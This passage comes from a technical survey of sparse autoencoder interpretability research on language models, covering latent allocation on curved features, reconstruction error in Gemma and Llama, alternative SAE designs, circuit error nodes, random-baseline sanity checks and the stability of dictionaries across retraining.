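Latents that cover a curve more finely are not available for other concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyze this as a problem of allocation. Suppose that feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of tokens and adds Lᵢ(nᵢ) to the loss each time when it has nᵢ latents. The SAE then has to divide its N latents so as to minimize

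Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

Adding more latents for a curved feature can keep lowering an SAE's loss, whereas for a feature with a single direction, only the first latent lowers it. Suppose a curved feature occurs on 1% of tokens and one more latent would lower the loss by 0.001 on each of them. That latent would lower the average loss per token by 0.00001. A latent for a new concept that occurs on one token in a million might lower the loss by 1 each time, but that would lower the average by only 0.000001, so the SAE does better by adding a latent for the curved feature.

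Whether this becomes a serious problem depends on how quickly features become rarer and how quickly a feature's loss falls as more latents represent it. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss of a feature represented by n latents is proportional to n^−β. The number of features learned grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N, if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would learn only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

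Michaud and colleagues doubt that real SAEs behave this way. Their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could use thousands of latents on a hollow sphere in many dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the center. When that distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The second case is more realistic, since the radius of the weekday circle also varies.

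One possible reason is that a latent with a threshold cannot select points by angle alone. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 is active up to 26 degrees from its direction at radius 1, up to 63 degrees at radius 2, and nowhere at radius 0.5. This reason would not apply to TopK SAEs, which choose the highest scores regardless of radius. But Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK SAEs also used about two latents per dimension when enough latents were allowed to be active.

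If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional feature, many of them would point in almost the same direction. Few latents had a neighbor that close in the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Michaud and colleagues examined. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbor was above 0.97, but in the one dictionary they checked further, those neighbors were dead. This is evidence against extreme crowding, at least in these dictionaries, but it is compatible with dilution in Llama, where a concept is spread over more latents than it has dimensions, though not necessarily over thousands. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a language model's features.

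### Where the model divides a curve

Even an SAE that wasted no latents could divide a curve in the wrong places. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that decompose each layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. On a temperature curve, the number of latents and the boundaries between them depend on the size of the dictionary, the sparsity setting and the temperatures common in the training text. The model's later layers might use the whole scale, or they might only distinguish temperatures above and below freezing. The curve could be the same in both cases, and an SAE trained on it would then learn the same latents.

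The years in Llama show how hard this is to judge. Many of the year latents that Bhalla and colleagues found are active every ten years, and others respond to particular decades. If the model represents a year as a single position on a curve, these latents are fragments of that curve. But the model may well represent the last digit separately, since the digit is useful for arithmetic and for writing dates. A latent for years ending in 7 would then be close to a feature of the model. Researchers could test this by changing the last digit while keeping the decade fixed and checking whether later layers treat the two separately.

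This objection applies to methods that recover whole manifolds as well as to single latents. Finding a smooth circle in the activations does not show that the model uses every angle on it. The weekday arithmetic experiments are more informative because they changed the position on the circle and measured the effect on the answer.

### SAEs designed for other shapes

Some researchers have changed the SAE instead of regrouping its latents afterwards. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of encoder builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK separates concepts by angle but uses the same number of latents for each input, regardless of the concept's dimension. In the paper's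 tests, TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's dimension.

Their alternative, SpaDE, gives each latent a location instead of a direction. The encoder converts the activation's distances from these locations into weights that add up to 1, most of them zero. The number of active latents can vary between inputs. On artificial clusters that no flat boundary could separate, SpaDE had a latent that identified its cluster perfectly, while the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of only about 0.5 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). SpaDE also did best on a vision model and on small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. But Hindupur and colleagues studied only mutually exclusive concepts.

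SpaDE adapts to curved shapes but brings back the problem of composed latents, which is serious because language model activations usually contain several concepts at once. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a month, a SpaDE latent has to sit at a particular combination, such as "Tuesday in March". Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, such locations cannot lie close to the concepts' separate manifolds. When they trained SpaDE on Llama, it explained about 62% of the variance, while most of the ordinary SAEs explained about 85%.

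Dalili and Mahdavi's design, SASA, still represents an activation as a sum of features, but it replaces single latents with groups of several directions. The SAE keeps the groups whose values have the largest norm. Within an active group, values can be positive or negative, and there is no penalty for using several of them, so one group can represent a whole circle. A separate penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a single group is the best solution for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, but their proof does not cover activations that combine several features.

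The table compares SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 small. All four had 24,576 directions and about 120 active values per token, which SASA arranged in groups of six. The concept families are sets such as weekdays, countries and colors.

| Measure | SASA | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
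| Absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predicting activity from a description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The results support the idea that single directions cause some of the gaps between latents, but the comparison for concept families is biased toward SASA. It scores a group of six directions as one unit, just like a single ordinary latent, and a group has more ways to respond to every member of a family. With groups of two, absorption for families rose to 43.4%, close to the rate for the best ordinary SAE. The first-letter test is fairer in this respect because it scores individual directions for every design. On that test, SASA's advantage depended on the sparsity setting, and with 60 active values BatchTopK did slightly better (9.1% against 10.7%).

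A group may also be too broad. One SASA group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions within it. This could be a general feature for time, or several features that the SAE combined because the group had six directions available. The penalty on dimensions only partly prevents this. In a test on artificial data, it reduced the average number of dimensions that groups used for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2.

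Interventions give better evidence that the model uses the groups. Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral 7B prompts that contained a sentence naming a weekday and then repeated it, stopping just before the name. Removing the part of the activation that lay in the weekday group's subspace lowered the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%, while removing a random subspace had no measurable effect. The group therefore carries much of the information the model needs to repeat the name, although the remaining 45% shows that the model has other sources for it. Because the intervention removes all eight of the group's dimensions together, it does not show which variable inside them the model uses. SASA does not identify one either, because any rotation of a group's directions describes the same subspace.

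## What no latent reconstructs: the error term in Gemma and Llama

Whatever shape its latents have, an SAE leaves part of each activation out, the error e = x − x̂. If the error contained only features that the dictionary had no room for, larger dictionaries should steadily remove it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 and found that the best result for a given amount of computation followed

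L = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

Here L is the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, and C is the computation used to train it, as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4. The first term is constant, and the second is a power law that falls so slowly that halving it takes about 4,000 times as much computation.

This floor is an extrapolation. Another formula, which Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs trained until they stopped improving, gives a floor of about 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.18 with 128. The floor also can't be an absolute limit, because an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate latent for every activation. But if part of the activation varies in hundreds of dimensions at once, as random noise does, covering that part takes so many latents that the error from it looks constant at any practical dictionary size. Gao and colleagues suggest noise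 or some other kind of structure as the cause.

The remaining error noticeably worsens a model's predictions. When the largest SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation, although the same SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure.

### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of 329 SAEs from two collections, Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B). They collected about 247,000 activations, skipping the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted three kinds of linear regression on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest.

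| Input | What the regression predicts | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Squared length of the error | 70–95% |
| Activation | The whole error vector | 15–72% |
| Squared error of a small SAE on a token | Squared error of a larger SAE on the same token | High, but lower when the SAEs differ more in size |

Larger SAEs therefore make large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The full activation predicted the size of the error much better than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation or the model's loss did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better.

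Features the SAE hasn't learned would explain why a linear probe can predict the size of its error. Suppose these features have directions yᵢ that are perpendicular to one another and to everything the SAE has learned, and each is either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the missed features that are present. A probe pointing along Σ sᵢyᵢ computes exactly this sum. With two missed features of strengths 3 and 2, it returns 9 when only the first is present, 4 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction would only be approximate. A probe could also predict large errors from any direction that marks the kinds of text where they occur, so unlearned features may not be the cause.

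### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression for the whole error vector finds the matrix B for which Bx comes closest to e. Engels and colleagues use it to divide the activation into three parts:

x = x̂ + Bx + n

They call Bx the linear error and the remainder, n, the nonlinear error. The cosine similarity between Bx and x was only about 0.5, so B does more than correct the length of the reconstructions, which in Gemma Scope are about 10% shorter than the activations. If it only corrected length, Bx would point in almost the same direction as x.

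Nonlinear error is the part of the SAE's error that a linear map of the activation cannot predict. It does not imply that the model has nonlinear features, because an SAE that activates the wrong latents, or gives the right ones the wrong values, also produces nonlinear error.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, but at a fixed L0 the nonlinear error stayed about the same.

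| | Small dictionary | Larger dictionary | Limit of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the SAE | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| Linear error | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Nonlinear error | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The linear map predicts half of the small dictionary's error (15 of 30 units) but only about a third of the larger one's (7 of 22). Of the small dictionary's linear error, 12 units come from features that a larger dictionary would learn. The other 3 are easy to predict linearly but never get latents. They could belong to a dense subspace that dense latents only partly capture. Engels and colleagues' extrapolation for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B follows this pattern, though they had to assume that nonlinear error stays constant beyond the dictionary sizes they observed. In some other layers, nonlinear error fell slightly as dictionaries grew.

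Their interpretation also assumes that a linear map can recover unlearned features and dense structure but not the SAE's own mistakes. To test this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations with known features and added noise either to these activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimate of dense structure correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise in its output. However, the method failed on activations built from random directions, so it depends on some property of real latents that random directions lack.

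### How the two parts differ

If the linear error contains more unlearned features than the nonlinear error, a second SAE should learn it more easily. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with about 16,000 latents, where the two parts were similar in size. The SAE for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error. The linear-error SAE's latents also scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. Across the full set of SAEs, the size of the linear error was easier to predict from the activation than the size of the nonlinear error, which also suggests that the linear part contains more unlearned features.

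These differences are modest. The new SAE still explained 41% of the nonlinear error, so that error has some sparse structure too. Some of that structure may come from the original dictionary, because a linear map from the original reconstruction alone predicts half of the nonlinear error.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect Gemma's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, perhaps slightly more for the linear error.

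Curved features could contribute to the nonlinear error, since covering a curve with straight pieces leaves an error that varies nonlinearly with position along the curve. But more latents should cover a curve more finely, and the nonlinear error in the middle layers did not shrink with more latents. It did shrink when more latents could be active at once, which fits the explanation Engels and colleagues prefer, that the SAE itself introduces most of this error. Their experiments neither rule out features that are not represented linearly nor provide direct evidence for them.

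### Whether SAE errors do more harm than random errors

Researchers also disagree about whether the error as a whole is unusually harmful. Early experiments on GPT-2 replaced an activation either with its reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the next-token predictions much more, which led researchers to call SAE errors "pathological". If that description were right, SAEs would be systematically losing the information that most affects the model's predictions.

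Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but found that much of the gap came from the choice of random points. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose later layers respond to only 50 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. A uniformly random direction has, on average, 6.5% of its squared length in those 50. An SAE's error could lie mostly within them and do far more damage, but so would almost any change that resembles real activations.

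A fairer baseline also has to avoid subtracting the original activation. In Stefan Heimersheim's interim research report on activation plateaus and sensitive directions, the random activations had the same mean and covariance as real ones, but the experiment moved the original activation x toward a new activation, x_new. The direction x_new − x removes original content as well as adding new content. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions containing −x have a larger effect on the output, so they used the difference between two unrelated activations, x₁ − x₂, either real or randomly generated.

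With this baseline, SAE errors generally changed the predictions about as much as other changes of the same size. The match was close at layer 6 but varied between layers for unclear reasons. In a note added later to the interim report, Heimersheim expressed less confidence in its finding that the model is especially sensitive to directions toward real activations.

The new baseline removes most of the evidence that SAE errors are exceptionally harmful, at least in GPT-2, but the errors still do about as much damage as equally large differences between real activations. A different training objective can reduce this damage. Lee and Heimersheim point out that SAEs trained to preserve the model's output generally have larger reconstruction errors but change the predictions less.

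The size of the error is also a poor guide to other qualities of an SAE. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B and tested how often a sum of individual latent effects got the direction of a change in behavior wrong. Across three behaviors, the frequency of these mistakes had a correlation of −0.11 to −0.01 with reconstruction error and 0.27 to 0.43 with SAR₁, the measure of interaction between latents.

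Reconstructions may also lack a property that makes real activations stable. Heimersheim found that real GPT-2 activations lie on plateaus, where small random changes barely affect the output, while changes to random activations affect it immediately. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from SAE latents have no such plateaus, even when they match the statistics and geometry of real combinations of latents.

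### Attempts to reduce the error

Engels and colleagues tested whether a weak encoder causes most of the nonlinear error. They kept the SAE dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that searches for good latents and values for each activation. With the same number of active latents, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. This makes it less likely that the error comes from poor encoding, although the dictionary's directions could still be wrong.

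Using information from earlier parts of the model worked better. SAE reconstructions of the residual stream at layer 19, and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it before layer 20, predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error.

Another approach is to train SAEs on a narrower range of text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues repeated the error analysis for the 9B model and found that both the size and the direction of the new SAEs' errors were harder to predict linearly. This supports the view that much of the linear error in general-purpose SAEs consists of features they have no room for.

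O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. But they also report a higher nonlinear error, measured as a share of the activation's total variance. On that measure, specialization reduced the linear error but not the nonlinear error, which may have increased.

A newer study shows that explained variance can hide much of the error. In many models, a few tokens have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions. As a result, a single direction can contain up to 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so nearly all the error lies in the rest of the activation. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then

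unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

In Gemma 2 9B, w is 0.70 at the middle layer, so an SAE that leaves 10% of the total variance unexplained misses about a third of the variance outside this direction. Qwen-2.5-7B was the most extreme case. Its SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the direction. The problem also affects Gemma Scope 2, a newer public collection, where the unexplained share of variance outside the direction is about 2.1 times the reported unexplained share of total variance. Skipping the first token removes the problem in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Qwen, so the Llama results of Engels and colleagues should be largely free of it.

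Engels and colleagues had suggested giving SAEs a separate channel for dense structure. Delisle and Tan tested a one-dimensional version by training the SAE on activations with the dominant direction removed, then adding that direction back. This reduced the error in the rest of the activation by 33.9% in Qwen, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested. A single dominant direction therefore accounts for little of the error in most models.

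### Error nodes in circuits

The error also causes problems for researchers who trace circuits, the sets of connected parts that produce a behavior. If they replace activations with reconstructions, they are no longer studying quite the same model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore kept the error as a node beside the latents. To measure a node's effect, they took pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and estimated how much the model's preference between "is" and "are" would change if the node took its value from the other input.

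In Pythia-70M, where SAE errors made up 1–15% of the variance, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement. With neurons as nodes, it took about 1,500 to explain half. But removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern with a different method of finding circuits. Each error node is a whole vector, so counting it as one node makes a circuit look simpler than it is.

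*What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines error nodes in Gemma 2 2B with phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model must follow with a plural verb. Removing the residual stream's error nodes destroyed performance, but restoring a small group of latents in the later middle layers recovered it completely. In the circuit that Marks and colleagues found for this task, an error node at layer 17 strongly influences a latent for plural subjects at layer 18, after which the error nodes matter much less. The errors might therefore contain unfinished versions of features that become latents a few layers later. However, the recovery does not establish what the errors contain, because restoring a latent for plural subjects supplies the information needed for the answer regardless of how the model normally obtains it. Linear probes on the errors gave inconclusive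 results.

The same post discusses *Circuit Tracing*, in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build attribution graphs by replacing a model's MLPs with more interpretable components. These graphs also need error nodes, which often account for a considerable share of the causal influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

Researchers handle the error in different ways when they compare circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes an error node if its estimated effect is large enough, while *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) leaves SAE errors out of its comparison with an earlier method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, keep the error so that the model's activations stay unchanged. Even then, they found no clear evidence that circuits of latents are both consistent across examples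 and specific to a task. Because treatments of the error differ, the number of latents in a circuit is weak evidence of how completely they explain a behavior unless researchers also report how much of the effect passes through the error.

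## Testing a dictionary against known features, random dictionaries and retraining

Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so measuring reconstruction error more carefully would not settle whether the latents are the right ones. But researchers can test a dictionary without knowing how the model uses its activations. They can train SAEs on artificial activations made from features they chose, compare a trained dictionary with a mostly random one, or retrain the same SAE from a different random starting point and see which latents reappear.

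### Recovering features that researchers chose

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of an average of 20 features, with strengths that varied around 1. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data, and then looked for the latent closest to each true feature.

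When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues then made the frequencies more realistic, so that some features were active in 6% of activations and others in about three per million. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%.

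The recovered features were almost all among the most common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for slightly more than half of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of an activation while missing most of the features, as expected when the loss rewards a latent in proportion to how often its concept occurs. Frequency does not explain the result for equally common features, though. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features, but the other SAEs learned different directions that still reconstructed the activations fairly well.

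Interference is unusually strong in this test. Suppose every active feature has a value of 1. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have cosine similarities of about ±0.1, so 20 active features add noise of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to a readout along any other direction. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features then have readouts above 1, compared with about 10 of the 20 active ones. An encoder that simply used the true directions would often pick the wrong features.

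*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbor is about 0.15, compared with about 0.35 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The features are also less independent. Two-thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is, and many features tend to occur together. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

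No SAE recovered the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it. The best SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. The gap must come from how SAEs handle overlap, correlation, hierarchy and a shortage of latents. Curved features can't explain it, because every feature in this test is a single direction.

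Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, are another example from the benchmark of good reconstruction with bad latents. They explained the most variance of any design but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better and matched the features even worse. A more powerful encoder can evidently improve reconstruction by using accidental overlaps between directions.

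Results on artificial data still depend on the details of the test. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last instead of first. With an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many Matryoshka latents stop activating when L0 is low. But Matryoshka also came last in Korznikov and colleagues' test with an L0 of 100, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement these dead latents explain.

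Board games allow a similar test on a network that has learned from data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) evaluated SAEs against the states of Othello and chess boards. The moves so far determine the position, so researchers can check whether a dictionary has a latent for a fact such as "there is a knight on f3". But these facts are properties of the game, and the model may not use them as features. The Othello model represents discs as "mine" and "yours", so a perfect dictionary for that model would do badly on a test for black and white discs.

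### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores can at least tell a learned dictionary from a largely random one. They trained SAEs with one part restricted:

- In the frozen decoder baseline, the decoder directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns as usual.
- In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.
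- In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder directions are random and never change, but the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives average results over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. For the two frozen baselines, it gives results from the better-performing method of drawing the random directions. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one or five latents, where guessing gives 0.5. In the editing test, researchers transfer latent values from one token to another, for example to change the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping French as its output for the language Parisians speak.

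| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The latents of the soft-frozen SAE were also almost as easy to describe as those of the fully trained one. A language model using the descriptions to predict whether a latent was active was right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% for the fully trained one.

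Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs holds only if one picks the best baseline separately for each test. The frozen decoder comes close in probing but falls far behind in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite. Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons with a baseline, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing.

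Probing and automated descriptions use only a latent's activations, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their good results in these tests do not show that random latents do well. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline. It reaches 0.638 in probing with one latent, which is well above chance, but with tens of thousands of random directions to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. Descriptions predict activity with more than 70% accuracy for only about 30% of its latents.

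### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most surprising results because it is competitive in reconstruction, description and editing. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions are too close to random to represent real features. They calculate a chance below 10^−315 that an arbitrary feature lies within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions. They conclude that the SAE must work by combining nearly random directions efficiently.

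The calculation shows that no latent can point exactly along a given feature, but not that the latents cannot learn about it. Suppose that r is a latent's random starting direction and t is a feature's direction, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

also has length 1. Its cosine similarity with the starting direction is 0.8, which the rule allows, and its similarity with the feature is 0.6. A latent can therefore move a long way toward any feature while obeying the rule. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular to any particular feature, so this is the typical case.

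Several such latents can represent the feature better together than one can alone. If four of them start from perpendicular directions and move toward the same feature, their sum has a similarity of 0.83 with it, because their components along the feature add up while their random components point in different directions. With ten latents, the similarity is 0.92. The dictionary has 32 latents for every dimension of the activation, so it may have room to represent a feature with several latents.

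Stricter limits provide better evidence for Korznikov and colleagues' view. When they required each latent to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, it could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the editing score was 0.681, compared with 0.562 when comparable directions could not move at all, so even small movements seem to matter. The editing test may also be too forgiving, because researchers train a mask to select which latents to transfer, and it can select many that each carry a little of the relevant information. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, all the SAEs scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test barely distinguished them.

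Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than of SAEs themselves, and the results support that narrower conclusion. An encoder that has learned nothing except its thresholds gets a probing score of 0.64, so a score of 0.72 is evidence for a meaningful dictionary only to the extent that it exceeds 0.64.

### How reliable the scores are

Such differences are useful only if they are larger than the noise in the test. Chanin repeated six kinds of evaluation from SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs, five times each on the same SAE with different random choices. For probing with one latent, scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. The fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by only 0.029 on this test, so running each once is not enough to tell them apart reliably. For probing with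 five latents, they differ by 0.052, which is well above the threshold of about 0.012.

Two of the SAEBench evaluations have more serious problems. Spurious Correlation Removal takes a classifier trained on data in which two concepts always occur together and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears when researchers ablate the latents for the unwanted concept. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether ablating the latents for one category damages only the classifier for that category. When Chanin ablated 500 latents at a time, scores on both tests fell as SAEs were trained for longer, as though training made the SAEs worse.

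Chanin also ran versions of these tests on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. A perfect dictionary, which had the true directions and values of the 4,096 most common features, scored lower on Spurious Correlation Removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Probing scores were a better guide and usually rose with how closely the decoder directions matched the true features, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features the SAE had room to learn. But they could not be used to distinguish good dictionaries from very good ones. Probes using 16 latents identified single features with more than 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, although the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

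Small design changes are even harder to evaluate. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished differences between variants from variation between runs of the same variant, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the others used the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study of probes. If a researcher trains each variant only once, the best score will often be due to chance.

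### SAEs for a model that has learned nothing

Another control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. As Korznikov and colleagues note, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs can produce interpretable latents even for transformers with random weights. Such a model has learned no concepts, but its input is ordinary text and it turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can easily learn latents for particular words and word fragments. People can describe these latents correctly, and the descriptions predict when they are active, even though the latents are features of the activations that the model never learned to use.

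The random-network control limits what researchers can conclude from a high interpretability score, but some interpretable latents are still good evidence of learning. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to mentions of the bridge in many languages and to images of it, and a random network wouldn't be expected to represent these inputs in similar ways. A latent for a single word is much weaker evidence.

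### Training the same SAE again

If an SAE's dictionary lists the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using TopK SAEs for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order, but started from different random weights. Because latents have no fixed order, they paired latents one-to-one across SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same counterpart both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

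Only 42% of the latents were shared between training runs. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Agreement was lower with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and higher with longer training. Very small dictionaries can be much more consistent. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), five training runs of an SAE with 15 latents agreed on 93.3% of them on average.

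One possible explanation is that each run learns a different selection of real features. Suppose a model has 1,000 rare features that are equally useful to the SAE, and the dictionary has room for 300 of them. Two runs that each learned a random 300 would share about 90, or 30% of their latents, even though every latent would match a real feature. Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicts its activity well.

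But random selection from a modest pool does not fit the results from further runs. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight. If each latent in Pythia had a 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So latents differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear, and many of the unshared ones either come from a very large pool or are not fixed features.

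Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents return when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About half of the latents returned in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth returned in at most 5%. These proportions depended on the type of SAE.

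| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Return in at least 95% of runs | Return in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first but leveled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Unstable latents were active less often than stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. To allow for the difference in how often they were active, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions.

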